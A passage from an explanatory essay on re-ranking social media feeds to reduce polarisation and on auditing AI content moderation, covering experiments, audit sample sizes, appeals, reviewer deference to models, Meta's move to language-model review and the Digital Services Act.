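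People's experiences got slightly worse. An index based on questions about useful information, meaningful connections, upsetting events and content that was "bad for the world" fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall, perhaps because news is often depressing and both add posts from unfamiliar accounts to the feed. Add News also had the largest effect on polarisation, so a curator who chose it for that reason would give readers a feed they liked less.

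There was no measurable change in well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of current news. Even Add News, which was meant to inform people, did not improve their knowledge.

Stray and colleagues planned the pooling in advance, which guards against picking the best of many results. The pooled figure shows whether researchers can reduce polarisation by changing a feed, but curators have to pick one method, and the evidence for individual methods is weaker. Uprank Bridging had a significant effect only in the version that also demoted toxic posts, but the difference between the two versions was not significant.

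The pooled times are also odd because they match the combined result of the two Uprank Bridging methods to within 0.001 minutes, although the other three methods had quite different effects. A simple average of all five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The match may occur because the statistical model compares people at the same stage of the experiment, and only the two Uprank Bridging methods had the same start date as the control group. Whatever the cause, the increase on X is less general than it appears from the headline.

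Platforms should also expect problems with scoring. The researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" after finding that it mostly detected long comments. Both Uprank Bridging methods used classifiers from Perspective API, which is closing, so anyone copying them will need a substitute.

### Why other experiments found more, or nothing

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) had already used a browser extension to rerank feeds on X. The extension picked out the political posts in each batch of 35 and moved those with hostile or anti-democratic content down or up. The categories of harmful content resembled those that Jia and colleagues had used. The experiment covered about 1,200 people over ten days of the 2024 campaign (Zaske, 2026, *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature*). Both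 liberals and conservatives who saw less of this content felt warmer towards the other party. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 points out of 100.

In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers working with Meta tested the chronological feeds mentioned earlier, and also tried removing reshared posts and demoting sources that agreed with the user's politics. They found no detectable effect on polarisation.

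The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. The 2020 experiments changed where posts came from or how the feed ordered them, regardless of how hostile the posts were. A chronological feed still contains any angry posts that the user's friends and followed accounts have just written. The two later experiments scored posts for the quality that the researchers cared about. This difference supports targeting hostility directly but doesn't prove that it works better, because the platforms, years and participants also differed.

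A ten-day experiment also measures something different from a six-month one, because it may catch a reaction that fades. Jia and colleagues' effect of 0.25 standard deviations after seven minutes seems a very optimistic estimate of the lasting effect beside the 0.027 measured after several months. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other methods for reducing polarisation, mostly single sessions, which found an average effect of 5.4 points but raised doubts about whether such effects last and whether the methods work on a large scale. A ranking can run every day for every user, which makes a smaller effect more useful.

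### Would a whole platform see a larger effect?

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. Their extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones kept the old ranking. If participants did half their reading on phones, and the effect grew in proportion to the share of reading re-ranked, re-ranking both devices would double the effect to about 0.05 standard deviations and 3 points, which would still be small.

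The rest of their case depends on how people respond to each other. Less polarised users tend to share less polarising posts, so their friends' feeds should improve too. Politicians and journalists who want attention would also have a reason to write more constructively. Both effects are plausible, but an experiment that changes individual feeds can't measure them. Authors may learn to satisfy the classifier instead of writing more constructively. If a platform rewarded "nuance" with the faulty classifier, they would learn to write longer comments. The lower satisfaction with two of the methods suggests that some readers might also leave for a livelier platform.

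It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to mostly video feeds, because the extension did not move photos or videos that lacked captions. People spend only 7 per cent of their time on Instagram and 17 per cent of their time on Facebook with content from friends or accounts they follow, according to Meta figures quoted in Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026). Most of the rest goes to recommended videos.

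A platform can explore such changes with simulated users before trying them on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) had 13,835 language-model agents react to posts from X. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced more than four times as much engagement with news as adding four posts at random positions. Such results could help the forum decide what to test first. But the simulation measures only what the agents would click, and the researchers say that simulations can't replace trials with people.

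### Who may choose the aim

A member who enjoys the bitter threads could object that the curators are using the feed to change how people feel about religion, and that nobody gave them the right to. The objection is stronger for a platform with a billion users in an election year. The measures also contain political judgements. The scale that Jia and colleagues used counts opposition to working with the other party as anti-democratic, but a voter on either side may refuse to compromise on abortion out of principle. Demoting moral outrage would also push down angry posts about real injustices.

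The usual reply is that every ranking embodies some aim. Jia and colleagues argue that feeds already encode values, usually implicit ones such as the importance of engagement, and that naming these values lets people see and adjust them. The 2024 data used in the study of X and its users' values support this. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) reports that X's ranking amplified posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. This resulted from a formula that gave great weight to replies, and presumably not from any decision by X to promote tradition.

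This argument shows that leaving the ranking alone is also a choice, but not that any particular alternative is better or that its supporters are entitled to impose it. Ranking to reduce polarisation is meant to change people's attitudes, whereas ranking by replies changes them as a side effect. The participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment had agreed to take part, but a platform's ordinary users would not have.

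The forum can avoid part of the problem by defining its aim in terms of posts. Members can check a claim like "We show fewer sneering remarks" against their own feeds, and it doesn't require them to like anybody. The curators should still measure attitudes to learn whether the change helps or harms, but they don't have to make the system maximise tolerance of Quakers.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a sneer and how heavily to penalise it.

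| Who chooses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The platform or its editors | Readers know whom to blame, and can leave a newspaper whose judgement they dislike. | Leaving a dominant platform is much harder, and its owners have commercial and political interests. |
| Researchers | They bring tested measures and publish their methods. | They may share a political outlook, and users can't remove them. |
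| Each user | Nobody imposes an aim on anyone else. | Few people touch their settings, and those who enjoy contempt will keep it. |
| A panel of users chosen by lot | People who will live with the result decide it after hearing both sides. | It is slow, and whoever writes the questions can steer the answers. |
| Raters from opposing sides, through bridging | Nobody has to write a list of approved qualities. | Groups outside the main division have little say, and the platform still decides to use bridging. |

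Stray and colleagues chose two of their five methods themselves, and a panel of academic judges selected the other three from a contest. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it would be a poor way to govern a platform because the judges aren't accountable to the users.

For a forum of this size, a panel is practical. The curators could draw thirty members by lot, making sure to include Quakers, critics of religion and people with no interest in the quarrel. Each would see the same posts in the old order and in two or three new ones, without being told which was which. The curators would adopt a new order only if most of each group preferred it or didn't mind it, then publish the weight and let any member switch it off. Only members who leave it on will see fewer sneers at Quakers.

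## Checking and correcting the system with human reviewers

The forum's panel approves a ranking based on one trial. Six months later, members will have invented new insults, and the developer may have replaced the model. The curators need people to keep checking the system's decisions, and the mistakes those people find depend on which decisions they review.

| Work | What people look at on the forum | Mistakes they can find | Mistakes they tend to miss |
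|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding uncertain cases | The 60 comments a day that score between 0.4 and 0.9 | Both kinds, within that band | Confident mistakes outside it |
| Auditing removals | A random sample of removed comments | Wrongful removals | Attacks that stayed up |
| Auditing the rest | A random sample of comments that stayed up | Missed attacks, though very few per hour of work | Rare kinds of attack |
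| Hearing appeals | Removals that members contest | Wrongful removals of people who complain | Nearly all missed attacks |
| Following up reports | Comments that readers flag | Missed attacks that somebody saw and minded | Attacks in threads where every reader approves |
| Investigating new harms | Sudden changes in language, news events, complaints from one group | Attacks that the rule or the model doesn't cover | Harms that nobody has thought of |

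Changing the policy is the remaining job, and a comparison of decisions before and after a change can expose mistakes in both versions.

Volunteers will probably spend most of their time on the first row, because those comments are waiting for an answer. But by the forum's earlier figures, the system removes two harmless comments a day that score above 0.9 and leaves up 26 attacks that score below 0.4. Volunteers who read only the uncertain band will see none of these errors.

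### How many decisions to audit

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin E, at 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

randomly drawn decisions. For an error rate near 5 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825. The forum removes 40 comments a day, so it would have to check every removal for 46 days. At three minutes each, that is about 91 hours of work. With a margin of two points, about 460 decisions would do.

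Each language or group that the curators want to report separately needs its own sample of 1,825 removals. If 5 per cent of the sampled removals are in Hindi, the sample contains only about 91 Hindi removals. The margin of error for Hindi is then roughly four and a half percentage points, so the error rate there could be nearly twice the average without the audit showing it.

Meta gives a 95 per cent range for the precision it estimates from such samples. This measure covers most, but not yet all, enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram. Because labellers make mistakes too, two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties.

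Error rates can look very different depending on the denominator. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content in the third quarter of 2025. The precision it reported for the same quarter means that up to about one in ten removals on Facebook was a mistake, and up to about one in eight on Instagram. Both can be true because Meta removed less than 1 per cent of all content, but the share of removals that were mistaken matters more to people whose posts were removed.

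Missed violations are much harder to count. If 0.5 per cent of posts violate the policy, an auditor who reads 1,000 random posts can expect to find five violations, but one audit might easily find two and the next nine when nothing has changed. If the system had caught four of five violations, its estimated recall would be 80 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Estimating a recall of 80 per cent to within five percentage points takes about 246 violations, which means reading about 49,000 random posts.

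Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. On a given day, the forum's auditors could read all 90 comments that score between 0.1 and 0.4, which should include about 20 attacks, and only 500 of the 9,810 that score lower. Each of those 500 then stands for about 20 comments, so finding one attack among them would add about 20 to the estimate of that day's misses, though the real number in that band is six. The auditors would have to pool many days of samples to get a stable estimate, so this method helps least with the attacks that the model scores lowest.

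Measured prevalence depends partly on who labels the sample. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. The forum can check for this effect by having newly trained reviewers relabel a few hundred comments from earlier audits. If their labels differ from the original ones, the change in reviewers will also shift the results of the next audit.

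### What appeals show

Appeals are an easy way to find mistakes because the people affected report them, but appeals don't give an error rate. In a month the forum removes 1,200 comments, 60 of them wrongly, so the true error rate is 5 per cent. If a fifth of the members whose comments were wrongly removed appeal, and one in twenty of the others do, the curators receive 12 justified appeals and 57 unjustified ones. Then 17 per cent of appeals succeed, and successful appeals amount to 1 per cent of removals.

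If the forum made its appeal form harder to find, there would be fewer appeals and fewer successful ones, and the system would seem to have improved. Members who write in a second language, or who have given up on the curators, may not complain at all.

A successful appeal is still good evidence about the item, but platforms can fail to make full use of it. A reviewer at Meta once wrongly added a cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed every copy that users posted. According to a 2022 report by The Verge, 215 people appealed and 98 per cent of them won, but each successful appeal reversed only one removal, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. On the forum, a successful appeal should prompt a search for other comments that the system removed for the same reason, and for any precedent that would lead it to remove more.

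Appeals rarely reveal missed violations, because someone whose attack stayed up has nothing to appeal. These violations come to light when a reader reports the post and somebody reviews it again. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) describes a Facebook post that accused Jewish people of enabling evil forces and blackmailing politicians. Meta reviewed the post and left it up. The company concluded that the post broke its hateful conduct policy only after the Oversight Board raised the case.

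### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Human review only helps if reviewers overrule the model when it is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is discouraging for moderation, where models keep improving.

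Showing people the model's reasons can make them defer to it more. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether or not it was correct. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too much on an assistant that showed its label, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence.

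Experiments with professional moderators are rare. One, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), found that moderators often ignored generic explanations, while structured ones cut the time they took to decide by 7.4 per cent. That experiment was about speed, and faster decisions don't show that moderators are checking the model carefully, since those who simply defer to it also decide quickly. None of these four works shows how often a trained moderator overrules a current language model on real posts.

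Reviewers' mistakes also change the arithmetic of thresholds. The forum sends comments with scores between 0.4 and 0.9 to a person on the assumption that the person is always right. If reviewers get a share e of cases wrong in both directions, a review costs

R + e[pM + (1 − p)W]

instead of R. With the earlier costs (a miss 1, a wrongful removal 4, a review 0.4) and an error rate of 10 per cent, the band in which review is worthwhile shrinks to between 0.62 and 0.86. At 20 per cent it runs only from 0.75 to 0.82. The comment that quotes an insult to condemn it scored 0.83, so the forum would now remove it unread.

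The forum can measure how much reviewers defer to the model in its own queue. Reviewers would see the model's answer for a random half of the uncertain comments, and only the comment, the thread and the rule for the other half. The curators would then label a sample from each half without knowing which half a comment came from. If reviewers correct 75 per cent of the model's mistakes when they can't see its answer and 40 per cent when they can, the forum should hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Earlier tests showed that a model's explanations may not describe how it reached its decision, so reviewers lose little by reading them last.

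### Meta's move to language-model review

Meta is running the largest known test of how much of reviewers' work models can take over. Its March 2026 plan was to use more advanced AI in enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models, and names Accenture among the firms whose staff had reviewed posts by hand.

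Meta reported that in early tests its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while earlier systems had covered about 80 languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would still write the policies, train and check the models, and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The company promised to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests.

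heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the fullest summary of a Financial Times report from June. Language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned for them to handle 90 per cent of requests for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the planned 90 per cent as a share of staff in its headline, but it is a share of review requests. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta disputed that motive and pointed to quality, citing the figures mentioned earlier of 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and 10 per cent more violations found.

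Some Meta employees disagreed with how quickly the company was adopting AI moderation. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* quotes an insider as saying that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a quick change. Others complained that Meta had too few measures of performance, which the company denied.

The employees mentioned earlier, who complained about wrongful removals outside English, also told the Guardian in November that the change had been a mess. One of them had tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed, Harrison Dupré writes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Even people who knew someone at Meta had trouble getting a mistake reversed. Summaries of the interviews conflict on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams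 kept two thirds or half of their staff, while Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that they were reduced to a half or a third.

Employees hear about the failures that reach them, so their accounts can establish that a problem exists but not how common it is. Outside counts have a similar limit. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* compares this with 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, but according to Infobae, only 514 of the 657 were on Meta's platforms, so the comparison overstates the rise. The increase from 210 to 514 is still steep, though it could partly reflect more people knowing where to complain. Infobae also notes that the cases don't prove that every decision was wrong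 or that AI caused it. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, 98 had a documented reply.

Meta's published measures have not worsened sharply. Precision in mid-2026 was slightly above the minimums Meta gave for the third quarter of 2025. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent in half a year, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. These figures are consistent with a modest average improvement, but they are global, so they can't confirm or refute the complaint about languages other than English.

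### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes than whom?

Counting mistakes requires a set of correct answers. Before deployment, Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the 13 per cent figure comes from the same kind of test, a mistake is a decision that differs from the one an expert would have made, and the model agreed with experts more often than ordinary reviewers did. That would be a sensible standard, but Meta hasn't said it used it. Infobae points out that there is no published definition of a mistake, no list of the languages tested and no independent check.

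The size of the gain depends on what "13 per cent fewer mistakes" means. On the platform with a million posts a day, the strict setting catches 4,000 violations and wrongly removes 444 harmless posts. If those were the results of human review and a model found 10 per cent more violations, it would find 4,400. If the 13 per cent refers to the number of wrongful removals, they would fall to 386. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share would fall from 10 to 8.7 per cent, but there would be more removals, so the number of wrongful ones would fall only to about 419. That number could even rise if Meta used the cheaper reviews to check more posts.

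A model can also be better than human reviewers on average but worse for a particular group. Suppose 80 per cent of human mistakes occur in English and 20 per cent in other languages. A model that makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes in English and 15 per cent more in other languages makes 13 per cent fewer overall (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 13). Meta's claim and its employees' complaint could therefore both be accurate. Error rates and sample sizes for each language would show whether they are.

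### When a model replaces the people it learned from

According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. Those decisions are good training data in one respect, because somebody had looked at each case twice. But if most of the appeals were against removals, the decisions help a model recognize posts that were wrongly taken down and do very little to help it recognize attacks that nobody caught.

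Past decisions also go out of date. Suppose members of the forum start calling Quakers "porridge" as an insult. A reviewer who reads the threads every day will soon understand it, and the model can learn from that reviewer's decisions. If the forum has let its reviewers go, the model has only past decisions in which "porridge" means the food. Meta says its new systems adapt quickly to code words and slang, which is plausible for models that learn from large amounts of recent text, but someone still has to decide whether the new word breaks the rule.

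The greater danger is that the measurements will repeat the moderation system's errors. In March 2026 Meta said that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations and that its next reports would reflect this. Suppose one model removes the forum's affectionate jokes because it treats "mice" as meaning vermin, and a closely related model labels the audit sample. The second model will label the jokes as violations too, and the audit will report perfect precision. People who share a misunderstanding could cause the same problem, but two human reviewers are less likely to make all the same mistakes than two copies of a model.

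Letting models do much of the work would mean fewer people have to look at graphic material all day, and it would help platforms add capacity in small languages faster than they can hire. The forum could do this and still pay people to regularly label randomly drawn comments without seeing the model's answer. This takes far fewer people than reviewing every doubtful case, and the forum should keep these labelers even if it cuts all its other reviewers.

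### Changing the policy without losing track

When an audit or appeal reveals a gap in the rule, the curators have to change its text. For example, they might decide to allow jokes that members make about their own group, and extend question 5 of the prompt to cover them.

1. They record the change. The entry holds the old and new text, the model's version, the thresholds, the date, the person responsible, the reason and the expected effect. The forum also stores the version number with every decision.
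2. They relabel the cases in the reference set that the change affects, before seeing any new output, and run both versions on the whole set. Cases that have nothing to do with jokes should come out as before.
3. They run both versions on live comments for a week. Only the old version acts, while the new one's decisions go into a file.
4. They read every comment on which the two versions disagree.
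5. They release the new version to a tenth of the forum, then to half, then to everyone, with a rule written down in advance for when to stop.
6. They keep the old prompt, model and thresholds ready to run, together with a list of everything the new version has removed.

The fourth step finds the most. Out of 70,000 comments in the week, the two versions might disagree on 42:

| Old version | New version | Comments | What the curators find |
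|---|---|---|---|
| Removes | Allows | 30 | 21 are jokes by members about their own group, as intended. In the other 9, outsiders add "I can say this, my neighbour's a Quaker." |
| Allows | Removes | 12 | None is a joke. The new wording has changed how the model reads other comments. |

The total number of removals falls by only 18, so a curator who looked only at that total would see a small change in the right direction. To learn how many of the 42 flips are due to chance, the curators can also run the old version twice on the same comments. If the two runs differ on ten comments, about ten of the flips need no further explanation. The nine outsiders do need one, so the curators tighten the wording and start again from the second step.

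A staged release catches crude failures but not subtle ones. If the new version handles a tenth of the traffic, it removes about four comments a day, or 28 in a week. At the normal error rate, one or two of those would be wrong, which is too few to distinguish a normal rate from a doubled one. But a fault that removed every comment containing the word "Quaker" would be obvious within the hour. Meta had a crude failure in late 2025, when a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period.

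Going back to the old version doesn't bring back the comments the new one removed, so the sixth step includes a list. Appeals need the version number as well. If a member contests a joke that the forum removed before the change, the curators should restore it under the new rule, but shouldn't count the removal as a mistake by the old system.

Palla and colleagues call such a record a "prompt genealogy" and compare it to programmers' version control. They warn that documenting every small edit creates needless work, yet even a change of punctuation can alter decisions. The forum can avoid most of this problem by having software save every edit automatically and asking for a written reason only when an edit changes the rule's meaning or changes more decisions than rerunning the old version does.

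Switching to a new model calls for the same steps, even if the policy text doesn't change. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can apply the same rule differently, as the tests on Bluesky's rules showed, so a switch can change what users may say without any edit to the policy. The record should also include the thresholds. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* explains that one model predicts whether a post falls into a category such as hate speech, while a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. A log of the prompt alone would not show a change in the second system.

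### What outsiders can check

The Digital Services Act gives users some means of checking a platform's decisions. Platforms must provide a statement of reasons that names the rule, the facts and any use of automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so in Europe an appeal can reveal a missed violation.

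Platforms must decide these complaints, including those about removed posts and disabled accounts, under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The rule does not specify how much supervision is enough. A reviewer who approves a hundred of a model's answers an hour may technically comply, but the experiments on deference suggest that they would catch few wrong answers. An auditor could test this by adding unmarked cases with known answers and counting how many of the model's mistakes reviewers overturn.

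Platforms that recommend content must set out in their terms the main criteria that determine what users see and why some matter more than others. They needn't publish weights, so a platform could comply by saying that replies matter more than likes, without saying how much more. Small companies are exempt from the duties on complaints and recommendation criteria, but they must still give reasons for removals. The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year.

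Enforcement of the Act has been slow to address moderation decisions. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied any breach. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, none of which concerned the accuracy of moderation. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommender.

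The Oversight Board works from single cases, so it can show how a mistake came about but not how often such mistakes happen. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the plans Meta announced in March. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. They asked for regular audits based on actual performance and urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how well the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

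The Board issued its first ruling on disabled accounts on 4 June, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board upheld the ban on an account with over 70,000 followers that had repeatedly threatened a journalist, but criticised how little Meta tells people about such decisions. LatestLY reports that the Board recommended a dashboard showing each user's violations, penalties and appeals, and asked Meta to disclose when AI is involved in a decision.

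A volunteer forum has no such board, but it can easily adopt part of the idea. Each quarter, two members of the panel that chose the ranking could draw the audit sample, so that the curators don't choose the cases used to judge them. The forum would then publish the number of removals checked, the number found wrong and the text of the rule in force at the time.
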